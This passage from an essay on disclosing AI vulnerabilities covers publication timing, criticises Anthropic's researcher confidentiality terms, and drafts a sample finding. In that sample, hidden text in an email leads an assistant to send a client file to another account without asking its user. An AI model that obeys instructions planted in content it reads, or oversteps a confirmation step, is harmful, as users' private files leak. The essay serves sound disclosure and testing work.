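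It therefore does not follow from the withdrawal that the report was wrong, or from the new filter that the old one was dangerous. The order took effect three days after the model's release, and the two sides were still arguing over severity when the order ended. A confidential rerun by a body that both sides trusted could have addressed that argument directly, and would have been far less disruptive than shutting off the models for more than two weeks.

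### When a finding can become public

The right time to publish depends on who still has to fix the weakness. A developer can usually fix a hosted assistant for everyone at once, so Permiso could publish its Copilot findings the day after Microsoft finished rolling out its fixes. But a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another's model. In that case, the finder can announce the weakness after the first fix and withhold the exact input until the other developers have had time to test it.

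In its security rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree the timing. Until they have written confirmation, researchers may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or a third party. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Read literally, they would also stop a researcher from taking a rejected report to CERT/CC for a second opinion. A better rule would exempt recognised coordinators and set a date after which the researcher may publish if the developer has not replied.

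The terms of Anthropic's model safety programme are much stricter. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may freely reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part. They need permission to describe a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, while Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

The reasons for keeping prompts and answers about biological weapons secret are strong, but the reasons for hiding the number of successful jailbreaks are much weaker. Anthropic published such figures for its public challenge in February 2025, and could publish them each year for the private programme, along with the time each repair took. Without those figures, the absence of published jailbreaks is no evidence that participants have found none.

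### How to word a public finding

A public finding should let a reader see what someone tested and how far the result extends. Harbour's developer might publish this:

> On 18 November 2026, hidden text in an outsider's email caused Harbour Pro 4.2.1 for Windows to send an invented client file to another account without asking the user. This happened in 6 of 20 runs (95% interval 15–52%) and in none of 20 runs without the hidden text. According to Harbour's help page, the assistant will ask first. The app lacked a confirmation step. After we added one to a test copy, the app sent no files in 20 runs. The model may still try to send files in response to hidden text. We have not tested every kind of attachment, and we do not know whether any customer lost a file this way.

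The shorter "Harbour leaks client files" would suggest that every version does so all the time. Readers can use the date and version to check whether the finding applies to the product they use, and the two counts to judge the failure rate and the role of the hidden text. The account of the cause includes the test that supports it, and separates the missing confirmation step from the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, which the repair did not change.

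The last sentence of the finding should name doubts that somebody could investigate, such as "we have not tested every kind of attachment", so that the next tester knows where to start. Customers learn nothing from a general statement like "more research is needed".

The same approach works for a disputed case. A fair statement about Fable 5 would describe the request and the result that both sides accept, then add that the public accounts do not include a failure rate for the original technique or show what it would have produced on harder code.
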